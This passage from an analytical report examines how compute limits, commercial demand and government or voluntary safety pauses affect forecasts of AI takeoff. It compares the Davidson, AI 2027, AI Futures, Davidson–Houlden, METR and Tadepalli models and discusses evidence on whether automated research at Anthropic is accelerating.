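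The delay from this rule depends on how much better the new model is at research. Suppose AI research goes twice as fast with the old model as with no AI, and 2.5 times as fast with the new one. A laboratory that waits 14 days loses 7 days of unaided progress, which it could make up in less than three days with the new model. If the new model made research 10 times as fast, the laboratory would lose 112 days of unaided progress, or about 11 days of work at the new speed. The rule therefore causes little delay at today's rates of improvement and much more in a fast takeoff, when people would have the least time to assess each model.

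Even then, a single 14-day wait can set research back by at most 14 days of work at the new speed. Such waits would slow a takeoff substantially only if new models arrived every few weeks and each one required a wait.

### Calls to slow development

Amodei had argued for a slower pace in September, in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators in laboratories, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating with other countries. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed on the need to pace development and promised to match Anthropic's commitment to outside evaluators, the news agency ANI reported.

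InfoCity's *Anthropic поставил на паузу обучение новой модели Claude из-за риска бесконтрольного саморазвития* (2026) reports that Amodei went further in his second essay, which announced the delay to pretraining, and asked the US government to require independent safety audits and pauses of 60 to 90 days between generations of models. If a generation would otherwise take six months, the pauses would stretch that to eight or nine, so new generations would arrive a quarter to a third less often. Research during the pauses could improve each generation and recover some of the lost progress.

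Commenting on OpenAI's August pause, former OpenAI board member Helen Toner argued that pacing means laboratories take enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, by choice or because they have to. She thinks the length of the delay is the wrong focus. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports her view but notes that nothing guarantees the companies will take enough time, and that market pressure will partly determine how long their efforts last.

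Investors didn't punish Anthropic for its delay. Around the time of the November announcement, its shares were up 8%, at $99. The offer price weeks earlier was $83. Other news may have raised the price, and shareholders might react differently if the company began losing customers because of a delay.

### Do rules slow research or only release?

So far, there is strong evidence that government rules mostly affect release. The European and state laws tie their main deadlines to releases and accidents. The June order removed finished models from use, and the request to OpenAI limited who could try a new one. None of these measures required a laboratory to stop training. A laboratory that can't release a model can still use it to build the next one, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

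Cunningham and colleagues think political and regulatory constraints could slow deployment considerably even if AI progress met the technical conditions for self-sustaining acceleration.

OpenAI's own safety requirements also affect release. The company held back GPT-6.1 Astra, and its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that the requirements "slow the pace of model releases". OpenAI now also requires a safety review before a model can move from research to use by its own employees. Reviews at that stage delay researchers' use of a new model, so they can slow research even if the public never hears of the model.

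Cunningham and colleagues point out that regulation might also require laboratories to keep employing people for research that AI could do. If a law demanded human approval for every large experiment, for example, the time taken by approvals would limit the speed of research, as in Amdahl's law. No law described here imposes such a requirement.

The self-imposed halts are the best evidence that safety measures can slow research directly, but they are weaker evidence of how laws would affect it. The companies chose what to stop, let other research continue and decided when to resume. A legal halt might last longer because a regulator would have to agree that the problem was fixed. It might also cover every laboratory at once, so that none could gain on a competitor by continuing. The threat of such laws may have influenced the companies' decisions, although Anthropic and OpenAI had other good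 reasons to fix their security.

### Competition with China

The usual argument against stricter rules is that they would slow American laboratories while Chinese ones continued. In September, Trump said that the US was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported. Days later, he signed an accord with the companies that let them decide how much to slow down.

The strength of this argument depends on the length of the delay. Recent estimates put Chinese models roughly four to eight months behind American ones. A single six-week delay, even if every American laboratory joined in, would use up between a sixth and a third of that lead. If a generation otherwise took six months and Chinese progress didn't slow, pauses of 60 to 90 days between generations would use up three or four months of the lead each year. At that rate, it would last one to three years.

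That calculation probably overstates the danger, because if American companies released fewer models, Chinese laboratories would have less to copy. Export controls on chips would also still limit how quickly Chinese laboratories could take the lead. But a pause that delayed training while leaving existing models available would give those laboratories more time to learn from the models.

For a laboratory that pauses alone, other American companies are more immediate competitors than Chinese ones. Anthropic's delay gives OpenAI and Google six weeks to train while Anthropic waits. A rule that covered all three would remove that disadvantage. The companies could also try to agree on a pace among themselves, but such an agreement might break antitrust law, so they would probably need the government's approval.

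## How do takeoff forecasts treat the three constraints?

A forecaster can model a constraint, assume that it won't matter, or adjust the forecast for it by judgement. Most takeoff forecasts model limited compute, but very few model commercial demands or government action. Most results therefore describe how fast research could go at a laboratory that put research first and that nobody stopped.

### Davidson's model of 2023

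Later forecasts draw heavily on a model that Tom Davidson built for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), Davidson assumed that AI becomes steadily more capable as developers use more training compute and better algorithms. He based his estimate of the compute needed for human-level AI on comparisons with the human brain.

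The model splits research on AI software and hardware into many tasks. AI that can do 20% of them needs less effective compute than AI that can do them all, and that gap largely determines how long takeoff lasts. As AI takes over tasks, it adds to the labour available for research. The model combines this labour with compute for experiments to calculate how fast software improves, allowing for ideas getting harder to find. Better software and more training compute then let AI take over more tasks. Epoch AI coded the model and put it online with adjustable settings, as *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes.

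Davidson predicted it would take about three years to go from AI that could do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that could do all of them. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, he expected significantly superhuman AI within another year.

Compute affects every stage of Davidson's model, and it grows as companies spend more and design better chips. Commerce matters only through that spending, and none of the main inputs represents a government restriction. With his settings, the model predicts human-level AI in 2040. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), both compute and algorithms have since improved faster than he expected, and updating the model with newer data moves the date to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

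A later Epoch AI model called GATE gives commerce a larger role. In GATE, software research depends on how much of the world's output is invested in it, so better software can't directly increase research, which makes takeoff slower. Kokotajlo and Lifland prefer Davidson's version, in which the same chips can run more AI researchers as soon as the software improves.

### How the AI 2027 forecast works

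Kokotajlo and Lifland start from a later point than Davidson. They assume that a superhuman coder exists in March 2027 and estimate how long human researchers would need to reach each further milestone by improving software alone. The researchers would have no help from the new AI, no extra colleagues or chips, and no larger training runs. Kokotajlo and Lifland then divide each estimate by the progress multiplier, which rises as AI gets better at research.

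| Milestone | Progress multiplier | Human-only time to the next milestone | Simulated time to the next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 years (15% chance of none) | 0.3 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 years | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 years | 0.16 years |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 | | |

A superhuman AI researcher matches the company's best human researcher, works 30 times as fast and has 30 copies running for every human researcher. A superintelligent AI researcher is better than the best human researcher by twice the gap between the best and the median. Artificial superintelligence has a similar lead in every kind of mental work.

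For example, the step from superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher would take four years of human work. A multiplier of 5 would cut that to almost ten months, and a multiplier of 25 to about two months. If the multiplier rises exponentially from 5 to 25 during the work, the step takes just under five months. The simulation also includes a 15% chance that the coder is already good enough to count as a researcher, which lowers the median to about four months. Forecasters at FutureSearch gave a median of 0.55 years for this step and one year for the next.

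The four-year estimate combines several possibilities. Kokotajlo and Lifland give a 25% chance that the missing skills need new training exercises but no more compute, which would take people about two years. They give a 30% chance that teaching those skills would need more compute than the coder did. The company has no more chips in this thought experiment, so people would first have to find more efficient algorithms, which might take five years. They give another 30% chance that closing the gap needs new science, which might also take about five years.

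Kokotajlo and Lifland calculate the 19 years for the next step from their assumptions about earlier ones. They assume that, at the 2025 pace of research, it takes ten years to build an AI as good as the company's median researcher and five more to match the best one. Those five years raise the total from 10 to 15, a factor of 1.5. The next gap is twice as large, so they multiply the total by 1.5 twice more, which gives almost 34 years, or 19 more than 15. If they had assumed ten years instead of five between the median and best researcher, the same calculation would have given 60 years for the next step.

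By these estimates, human researchers would need well over a century to get from the coder to superintelligence. With the multipliers, it takes about a year, although the 80% range for superintelligence's arrival runs from June 2027 to after 2100.

### Where compute limits enter the AI 2027 forecast

Compute mainly affects the forecast by lowering the multipliers. Kokotajlo and Lifland arrived at the superhuman coder's multiplier of 5 by listing ways plentiful coding could get more out of the same chips.

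| Effect of plentiful coding | Estimated speed-up |
|---|---|
| Giving one urgent project all the chips for a time | 1.5 to 3 |
| Running smaller experiments where possible | 1.2 to 2 |
| Wasting fewer runs on bugs | 1.2 to 2 |
| Testing more in each experiment | 1.1 to 1.5 |
| Blind spots shared by every copy of the AI | 0.8 to 1 |

The largest gain comes from moving chips between teams. At present, giving a team all of the company's chips instead of 20% might make it only 1.5 times as fast, because the chips would sit idle while people wrote code. If coding took almost no time, the same change might make the team 5 times as fast. The estimates in the table multiply to 5.8, which Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered to 5.

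For the superhuman AI researcher, Kokotajlo and Lifland started with the company's present staff working 30 times as fast. Each person would have a thirtieth as much compute for every hour of thinking. They had guessed that a laboratory with a tenth of its compute would keep 40% of its pace, and for a thirtieth they estimated 22%, so the 30-fold gain shrinks to about 7-fold. Having 30 times as many researchers triples that, and making all of them as good as the best multiplies it by 2.5. Copies of one AI lack the variety of a human staff, which cuts the result by about half, to a 26-fold gain.

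Kokotajlo and Lifland checked this against a survey of five current or former employees of frontier companies, and got 24. When they instead listed separate speed-ups, as they had for the coder, they got 417, which they rejected because it seemed too high. They may be right, but the estimate depends heavily on the method.

The later multipliers depend on research judgement, or "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. In the survey of eight researchers mentioned earlier, the median guess was that a company where everyone had the best researcher's judgement would progress 3.25 times as fast as one where everyone had the median researcher's. Two improvements of that size give a factor of about 10, which raises the multiplier from 25 to 250, and a further factor of 8 raises it to 2,000. Kokotajlo and Lifland agree that without better judgement, research would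 soon run short of chips, but they think judgement could eventually become at least 1,000 times as valuable as the best human's.

A firm limit on the multiplier would make takeoff much slower. In Davidson's formula, fixed compute limits research to 32 times today's speed if *ρ* is −0.2, and 5.7 times if it is −0.4. With the same human-only times, takeoff would last about four years in the first case and 21 in the second. But the number of chips wouldn't stay fixed for that long. If a laboratory's compute grew 2.5-fold a year, it would have 39 times as much after four years. Fixed compute is therefore a reasonable simplification for a takeoff of a few months, but not for a slow one. Kokotajlo and Lifland list the omission of compute growth among the forecast's limitations.

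These calculations do not include customers or governments. Daniel Filan, the interviewer in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), distinguishes the story that website visitors read from the numerical forecasts in its appendices. The government intervenes in the story, but the takeoff forecast has no term for government intervention.

In December 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement and is highly uncertain. They consider this unavoidable because "there simply isn't enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively." The disclaimer applies especially to compute, because the 40% figure and the value of better judgement both rest on very small surveys.

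### Newman's objection

Newman, who objected to these multipliers in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, gave an example in the comments with 200 research activities, each making up at least 0.1% of the work. If AI barely speeds up ten of them, at least 1% of the work takes about as long as before, so research as a whole can go at most about 100 times as fast.

A commenter replied that a superhuman AI researcher would, by definition, do even those ten activities as well as the best people and 30 times as fast, which would raise the limit from 100 to 3,000. One of the forecasters added that they had already accounted for such bottlenecks.

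Newman largely accepted this, but he thought that before such a system existed, even a huge number of fast AI researchers might achieve little if they chose experiments badly. The commenter thought AI 2027's multipliers were too high, but that it also overestimated how long the work would take humans alone. On balance, he expected a somewhat slower takeoff. He also argued, rightly it seems, that the case for a low multiplier after full automation has to rest on compute, because Amdahl's law is no longer a reason to expect one.

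Newman's other main criticism was that the forecast is a chain of guesses, each depending on the one before, so the result deserves less trust than any single step. The December 2025 disclaimer concedes much of this.

### The AI Futures Model

On December 31, 2025, the AI Futures Project published a new model that covers the period before takeoff and takeoff itself. Its first milestone is an automated coder, an AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff. The AI Futures Project estimates when this will arrive from METR's time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete with a given reliability. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes to do the task.

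In the model, research depends on coding labour, experiment compute and research judgement. Coding labour makes experiments quicker to set up, the supply of compute limits how many the laboratory can run, and judgement determines how valuable each one is. To illustrate with invented numbers, if unlimited coding labour let a laboratory run only twice as many experiments on its chips, and better judgement made each experiment three times as valuable, research would go six times as fast. Any further gain would have to come from still better judgement or more chips.

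Better algorithms and growing training compute then produce an AI with better coding skills and judgement, which speeds up research again. Further improvements in coding matter less and less, because the laboratory can't run all the experiments its AI could code. The fastest takeoffs in the model therefore usually depend on judgement improving quickly enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find.

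The AI Futures Project models what would happen if compute and coding stopped improving, and compares how long successive doublings of research speed would take. In the AI 2027 forecast, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the one before, so if the first took a year, all the later ones together would take less than two and a half years. With the new model's median settings, each doubling takes 1.2 times as long as the one before, so if the first took a year, the fifth would take about two. Doublings still get shorter in 38% of the simulations, and in the others growing compute can keep progress going.

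With Lifland's median settings, the new model predicts a superhuman coder in December 2031, about five years later than one version of the AI 2027 timelines model did. Roughly one year of the difference comes from including experiment compute, which the earlier model left out, and another from expecting slower growth in the leading company's compute and staff. Two more come from expecting AI to contribute less to research before the superhuman coder arrives, and the last from other changes to the settings. Better treatment of compute and staff therefore explains up to two years of the difference.

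Lifland's simulations gave a 43% chance of going from an automated coder to superintelligence in less than three years. He raised this to 60% by judgement, because the model omits some things that could speed up takeoff. He reasoned that AI might also automate chip design, chip production and the wider economy, and that laboratories with plentiful labour could switch to research that needs less compute. He also expected the automated coder to arrive later than his simulations gave, partly because training data might run short.

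The model accounts for commercial demands only through its projection of the leading company's compute and staff, and has no separate term for government action. Kokotajlo suggested that if the automated coder arrives late, laboratories will have built up far more compute by then, so the takeoff that follows could be extremely fast. Restrictions that delayed coding research while data centres kept growing could have the same result.

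### What changed in 2026

In April's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo (2026) moved his median forecast for the arrival of the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. METR had released a new version of its measurements, and newer models had kept up the fast trend seen since 2024, so Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that the time horizon was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months instead of every 5.5. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he reduced the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one.

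These reasons all concern how well AI can code and provide no new evidence about how much compute limits research. The update therefore moved the predicted start of takeoff earlier but did not show that takeoff would be faster.

Other evidence on AI 2027's record was mixed. In an exchange published by Second Thoughts, a critic noted that, by the AI Futures Project's own estimate, AI was giving researchers only 17% of the uplift the scenario had predicted by then, while laboratories' revenue had reached 80% of the prediction. A respondent pointed out that revenue had since exceeded the prediction.

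In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported slightly shorter timelines and somewhat more confidence in them. The update added uplift and revenue as ways to predict when AI will automate coding. It uses revenue as evidence of what AI can do, but not to estimate how many chips will go to serving customers instead of research.

The August forecasts are conditional on progress being as fast as technically feasible. They therefore exclude delays that people choose or impose, such as a safety pause, a law that holds up training, or a company's decision to keep serving customers when its researchers need the chips. They still include the effects of physical shortages of chips and power, but it is less clear how to treat shortages caused by government restrictions on exports or data centres. To estimate when the milestones will actually arrive, readers need to add the likely delays from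 these excluded causes to the forecast dates.

By 10 November, when it published *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*, the AI Futures Project expected events to move much faster. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the change but not with the group's odds, and put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat less than 50%. He also noted that timelines would lengthen if laboratories or governments limited the pace of development.

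The AI Futures Project wants such limits. In August it published tentative proposals for regulation, and in November it published a plan to slow frontier AI development by reallocating compute. Its forecasts help make the case for government action, so it has good reason to show what would happen without that action.

### Davidson and Houlden's simulations

Davidson and Houlden simulate only what happens after AI has automated all of AI research. They assume that a company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which gives it 900 times as much research labour. They hold compute fixed. They estimate a 60% chance of more than three years of progress in one year, and a 20% chance of more than ten. These estimates depend mainly on how much faster research goes at first, whether it then accelerates, and how far software can improve before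 it reaches its limits.

Davidson and Houlden estimate the initial speed-up using surveys, AI 2027's estimates and a simple formula. The formula has an elasticity of substitution of 1 between labour and compute, so it puts no ceiling on the speed-up. With equal weights on the two inputs, thinking 30 times as fast speeds up research by a factor of 5.5, the square root of 30. Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies the speed by only a further 2.8, because people working at the same time often duplicate each other's efforts. Together these make research 15 times as fast. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8, with a range from 2 to 32.

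Fixed compute also reduces their estimate of *r*, the measure of returns to research effort. They started with 1.4, from research on image recognition, then raised it to about 4 to allow for AI becoming more capable as well as cheaper, and for improvements made after the main training. The lack of growth in experiments lowered it to 3, and the lack of larger hardware on which to find new algorithms lowered it to 1.7. They finally lowered it to 1.2 because they expect returns to diminish further before full automation. That is just enough for progress to accelerate at first.

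A rough calculation suggests that, of these assumptions, the initial speed-up matters most to the headline results. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of past AI progress to software, so three years of AI progress from software alone requires six years of software progress. Research at a constant six times its old speed would achieve that in a year, while ten years of AI progress in a year would require twenty times the old speed. Their range for the initial speed-up gives a 60% chance of at least 6 and a 17% chance of at least 20. The full simulations give similar chances of three and ten years of progress within a year, at 57% and 18%, so later acceleration and slowing seem roughly to cancel out over that year.

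The compute bottleneck has its largest effect on that speed-up. With a ceiling of 5.7 times, making three years of progress in one year would be just out of reach. Davidson and Houlden assume an elasticity of 1, which rules out such a ceiling.

The forecasts also assume that nobody stops research to understand the new systems, make them safe or assess legal risks. OpenAI's pauses took up about 14% of the second half of 2026. If all research stopped for 14% of the year, it would have to go seven times as fast the rest of the time to make three years' progress, and by the same rough calculation the chance of that would fall from 60% to 55%. Amodei's proposed pauses between generations of models would take up a quarter to a third of the year if each generation otherwise took six months. If research stopped completely during those pauses, the chance would fall to between 46% and 50%. It would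 fall further if generations were much shorter.

The simulations don't cover competition from customers for compute either, since they hold the compute available for research fixed. Davidson and Houlden call this assumption conservative because more chips would speed up progress. But it also means that the company never moves chips from research to a popular product.

### If compute grows more slowly

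*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* treats compute as the only driver of progress, because compute allows larger training runs and better algorithms. Time horizons and compute both grew at steady exponential rates from 2019 to 2025. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker conclude from this that the growth rate of time horizons is proportional to the growth rate of compute.

METR's early figures can illustrate how slower compute growth might delay AI progress. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) started with OpenAI's o1 model, which completed tasks 39 minutes long half the time, a measure called the 50% time horizon. If that horizon doubled every 218 days, it would reach one month in about 4.8 years. If a laboratory's compute growth then slowed from fourfold a year to 2.5-fold, close to the recent worldwide rate, and the horizon's exponential growth rate fell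 in proportion, the doubling time would become about 330 days and the same milestone would take 7.2 years.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker used OpenAI's projection of its compute and found that AI would reach a one-month horizon at 80% reliability seven years later than it would on the simple trend. Their experiments offered some support for the theory, but they describe this evidence as limited.

The model behind the seven-year delay assumes that AI researchers can't make up for missing chips, however good they become. This rules out a software-only explosion, so the delay is far longer than the one or two years that compute added in the AI Futures Model. METR took a middle view in its 2025 study. It expected limits on compute to slow the growth of time horizons somewhat, but more investment in algorithms to partly compensate. It also expected progress to speed up once AI could do tasks lasting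 tens of hours, because AI would then automate a substantial part of its own development.

Time horizons have grown faster since then, doubling about every four months by Kokotajlo and Lifland's 2026 estimates. This may still be consistent with the compute-only model. In 2025, Kokotajlo suggested that laboratories were rapidly expanding reinforcement learning from a small base, and that they couldn't keep doing so once it made up most of their training compute. If he was right, growing compute caused much of the recent acceleration, and that growth should slow. The November forecasts for 2027 will be a good test, since they will come true only if progress speeds up further.

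### The METR pilot survey

In 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts on AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters" (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) how likely progress was to become three times as fast. They defined this as effective compute growing as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The experts' median estimate was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%.

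Both groups thought physical compute was unlikely to grow significantly faster, and that acceleration would most likely come from improvements made after the main training. Tripling the overall pace of progress would therefore require a large speedup in software research. If physical compute kept growing at its old rate and had accounted for half of past progress, software would have to improve five times as fast.

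The forecasters also considered a scenario in which AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, but the experts' hardly changed, at 20.5%. In another scenario, a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers. The expert forecasters then thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, while some superforecasters remained much more sceptical. These sceptics evidently didn't think that having enough capable AI researchers would be sufficient for rapid progress.

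These numbers aren't directly comparable with Davidson and Houlden's. The 60% chance in their simulations assumes that AI has already automated research and that nobody interrupts it. Survey respondents could allow for slow automation, scarce chips, commercial choices and new laws, but METR's results don't show how much weight anyone gave to each.

METR treats the survey as a pilot. Only four of the eight experts had a computer science doctorate or research experience in machine learning. Some forecasts differed by several orders of magnitude, and the experts seem to have understood the questions differently. The survey is useful mainly because it is one of the few forecasts that don't assume their authors' view of the constraints.

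### Which constraints the forecasts include

FutureSearch, unusually, estimated commercial and political delays, attributing about one year to a group of causes that included both. The forecasts in the table below cover these delays less directly or not at all. Most of the factors they omit would slow progress. The important exception is extra compute, which would speed progress but is left out of the forecasts that hold compute fixed.

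| Forecast | Compute | Commercial demands | Government action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2023 | Modelled, including growth | Modelled only as spending on compute | Assumed away |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland, AI 2027 takeoff | Fixed supply; its effect on research left to judgement | Assumed away | Assumed away in the numbers, though present in the story |
| AI Futures Project, December 2025 | Modelled, including growth | Modelled only through projected compute and staff | No separate term |
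| *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* | Physical limits still apply | Choices that slow research assumed away | Assumed away |
| Davidson and Houlden | Fixed supply, with an elasticity of 1 | Assumed away | Assumed away, along with voluntary safety pauses |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | Modelled as the only driver of progress | Modelled only through OpenAI's projected compute | No separate term |
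| METR pilot survey | Left to judgement | Left to judgement | Left to judgement |

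## Is automated research overcoming the three constraints?

Most takeoff forecasts treat a laboratory's chips as given and leave out customers and governments. The AI systems that speed up research could also loosen the constraints on it by getting more out of each experiment, taking over product work from engineers, and improving inside a laboratory faster than legislatures can respond. Anthropic's research seems to have sped up in 2026, but researchers disagree about how much of the speedup came from AI and how much from more chips.

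### Getting more from the same chips

The simplest way to save compute is to run fewer bad experiments. Anthropic has compared Claude's decisions in AI research with those of human researchers. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Mythos Preview beat the humans 64% of the time in April 2026, while Claude models released in 2025 had won half the time. This is the company's own test, and it doesn't show how much compute the better decisions would save. The savings could range from almost nothing for avoiding a small mistake to thousands of chips for a week for cancelling a run that would have failed.

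AI agents can also monitor an experiment and stop it once the result is clear. If they stopped a third of a laboratory's experiments halfway through, it could run 20% more experiments on the same chips. Repeating that gain would be harder, because an experiment has to run long enough to produce an informative result.

Faster training code lets the same chips do more training. AI is well suited to writing it because a computer can check the result by timing the program. Cunningham and colleagues report that in the companies' own tests, models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, although the models often fail at complex debugging.

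Some of these gains are limited. If code already uses a chip at 50% of its maximum speed, a replacement can be at most twice as fast. And if two processes each use half the compute in training, eliminating the compute used by one only halves the total. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates until the parts that AI can't improve hold it back. They expect AI to help least with new model architectures, which are expensive to test, but Gundlach and colleagues traced much of the past gain in efficiency to one new architecture, the Transformer.

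AI could also help design better chips, but the benefits would arrive much later because manufacturers would still have to make the chips, and some of the factories they are planning won't open until 2028. The gain might also be small. Suppose an AI-designed chip did 20% more work for the same amount of silicon and memory (an invented number). Once it had replaced the old design in new production, the gain would equal only about two months of growth in chip supply. Better chip design could matter in a takeoff lasting several years, but would hardly matter in one lasting a few months.

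AI labour also needs chips. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for "internal coding inference", or running coding models for its own staff, had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must have started at 1% or less, since it can't exceed 100%. If it had reached 10%, it could grow at most tenfold more, and that growth would take chips from experiments and training.

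Cunningham and colleagues interpret the increase as a sign that AI has become much more valuable to research. That seems reasonable, since OpenAI wouldn't use scarce chips this way without expecting a benefit. But the figure is self-reported, and it measures the agents' compute use rather than their discoveries.

### Handing product work to AI

AI can take over some of the product work that competes with research for staff. Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, which presumably included a good deal of product code.

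Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 engineers, half of them working on products. If AI did all the product work and those 500 engineers moved to research, research labour would double. Davidson's formula, with equal weights on labour and compute, implies that research would then be about 1.4 times as fast. The real gain would probably be smaller, because engineers who are good at building products aren't necessarily good at choosing experiments.

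More efficient models could free some of the chips that serve customers, which moving engineers doesn't do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, an October 2026 paper by Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI, cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed to run open models at a fixed level of performance by a factor of about 3.2 each year. If demand stayed the same, serving customers would take less than a third as many chips after a year.

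Anthropic's spending on compute for paying customers more than doubled in the year to the first half of 2026. Better and cheaper models attract more customers, so automation may increase total demand for chips even as it reduces the compute each answer needs. However, the extra customers also help pay for more chips.

### When would progress sustain itself?

Automated research could weaken all three constraints and still slow down eventually, because new ideas get harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues set out a condition for self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up without more staff or chips:

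return to research × response of research effort to capabilities × response of capabilities to algorithms > 1.

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Research effort includes people, experiments and AI systems that do research. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and effort both grow about threefold a year, which gives a return of 1.

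They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). They use 6.5 for the last term, based on how ECI scores rise with training compute. On this estimate, tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points to a model's score.

The middle term is how much research effort rises when AI gains one ECI point. With the other two terms at 1 and 6.5, the condition becomes

1 × response of research effort × 6.5 > 1,

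so each point has to raise research effort by about 15%. Seven points would then roughly triple research effort, which is enough to produce the next tripling of efficiency as quickly as the last one. If each point raises effort by more than that, progress accelerates; if it raises effort by less, progress slows down.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic would therefore have met the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

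To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025 with the first version of Claude Code and scores 16 points lower. Early studies hadn't conclusively shown that AI made engineers more productive, but Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain from using Mythos Preview. Spread evenly over 16 points, that gain is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that progress isn't yet self-sustaining but that the feedback is getting stronger.

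### Why the 15% and 9% could be wrong

Cunningham and colleagues call this a very rough calculation and warn that the model itself may be wrong. They have almost no direct evidence for the middle term, and they think the fourfold gain is very probably an overestimate. The fourfold figure also measures only how much faster people work, which is one part of research. If labour and compute contribute equally, a fourfold gain in labour only doubles research effort, and the 9% falls to a little over 4%.

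However, 9% is an average over 16 points, and the latest models have probably contributed more per point than earlier ones. So the average could stay below the threshold for some time after the newest models have passed it.

The 15% threshold is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but they also cite an estimate of ten times. The higher estimate would raise the return to research to about 2.1 and lower the threshold to 7%, which a gain of 9% would exceed.

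Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold instead. Suppose running AI researchers takes 5% of research spending and grows 100-fold every six months, while staff and experiments continue to grow threefold a year. If algorithms still improve threefold a year, the return to research falls to 0.73 and the threshold rises to 21%. Nobody outside the laboratories knows the real share, which is one reason the paper recommends that companies publish it.

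The 6.5 figure is uncertain because it comes from the effect of training compute. Applying it to algorithms assumes that a better algorithm helps as much as an equivalent increase in compute. If the best algorithms help only in ever larger training runs, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the Transformer, a laboratory with fixed compute would gain fewer points from them.

Cunningham and colleagues also describe a way to estimate the middle term from spending instead of surveys. Older research implies that a gain of one ECI point is worth about as much as running 15% to 30% more AI researchers. If AI researchers take up a tenth of research spending, one point raises total research effort by only 1.5% to 3%. For one point to raise it by 15%, a laboratory would have to spend at least half of its research budget on AI researchers, leaving much less for experiments. The estimate may be too low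 for current models because the research dates from 2023, before coding agents.

### Two requirements for an explosion

Cunningham and colleagues combine everything AI contributes to research in one term. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work that each chip does on those tasks. A software intelligence explosion requires both to improve quickly.

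If AI can do half of all research tasks, even unlimited AI labour raises research output only about sixfold under Tadepalli's main assumption about how tasks depend on one another, because people still have to do the other half. If AI can do nearly every task but becomes no more efficient, the laboratory has to spread the same chips over more tasks and soon runs short of AI researchers.

Tadepalli measures each requirement by how many times capability or efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. An explosion needs both numbers to be above 1. (For capability, he counts doublings of the maximum research output that unlimited AI labour would allow.)

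| Requirement | Main estimate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 |

The capability estimate uses METR's time horizons and the lengths of its test tasks. Tadepalli calculates that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the research work that previously only people could do. The calculation assumes that a laboratory's research resembles METR's tasks and that AI can do any task shorter than its horizon.

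The efficiency estimate comes from comparing two growth rates. Efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold, so the return is just above 1. Published estimates of efficiency growth range from about 9% a year to more than threefold. Tadepalli finds that knowing the true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion happens, more than knowing everything else in the model combined.

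He ran 200,000 simulations with different input values, and 49% produced an explosion. He stresses that this figure isn't a probability, because he chose the input ranges to cover the published evidence. In 80% of the simulations, efficiency was the weaker of the two.

The model leaves out compute for experiments and includes only the chips that run AI researchers, so the researchers never wait for an experiment. The 49% figure is therefore not evidence that AI can overcome a shortage of experiments. If research depended on experiments as strictly as Whitfill and Wu's second estimate suggests, none of the simulations would produce an explosion unless better algorithms also reduced the compute needed for useful experiments.

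Tadepalli lists other omissions from his model, some of which make it understate the likelihood of an explosion. In the model, AI never takes over every research task, and an AI that chose experiments better than the best human would count only as more efficient. The AI Futures Project's fastest takeoffs depend on that kind of judgement.

### Is Anthropic's research speeding up?

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to measure how much AI was speeding up its research. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and data on training, compute and staff, and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

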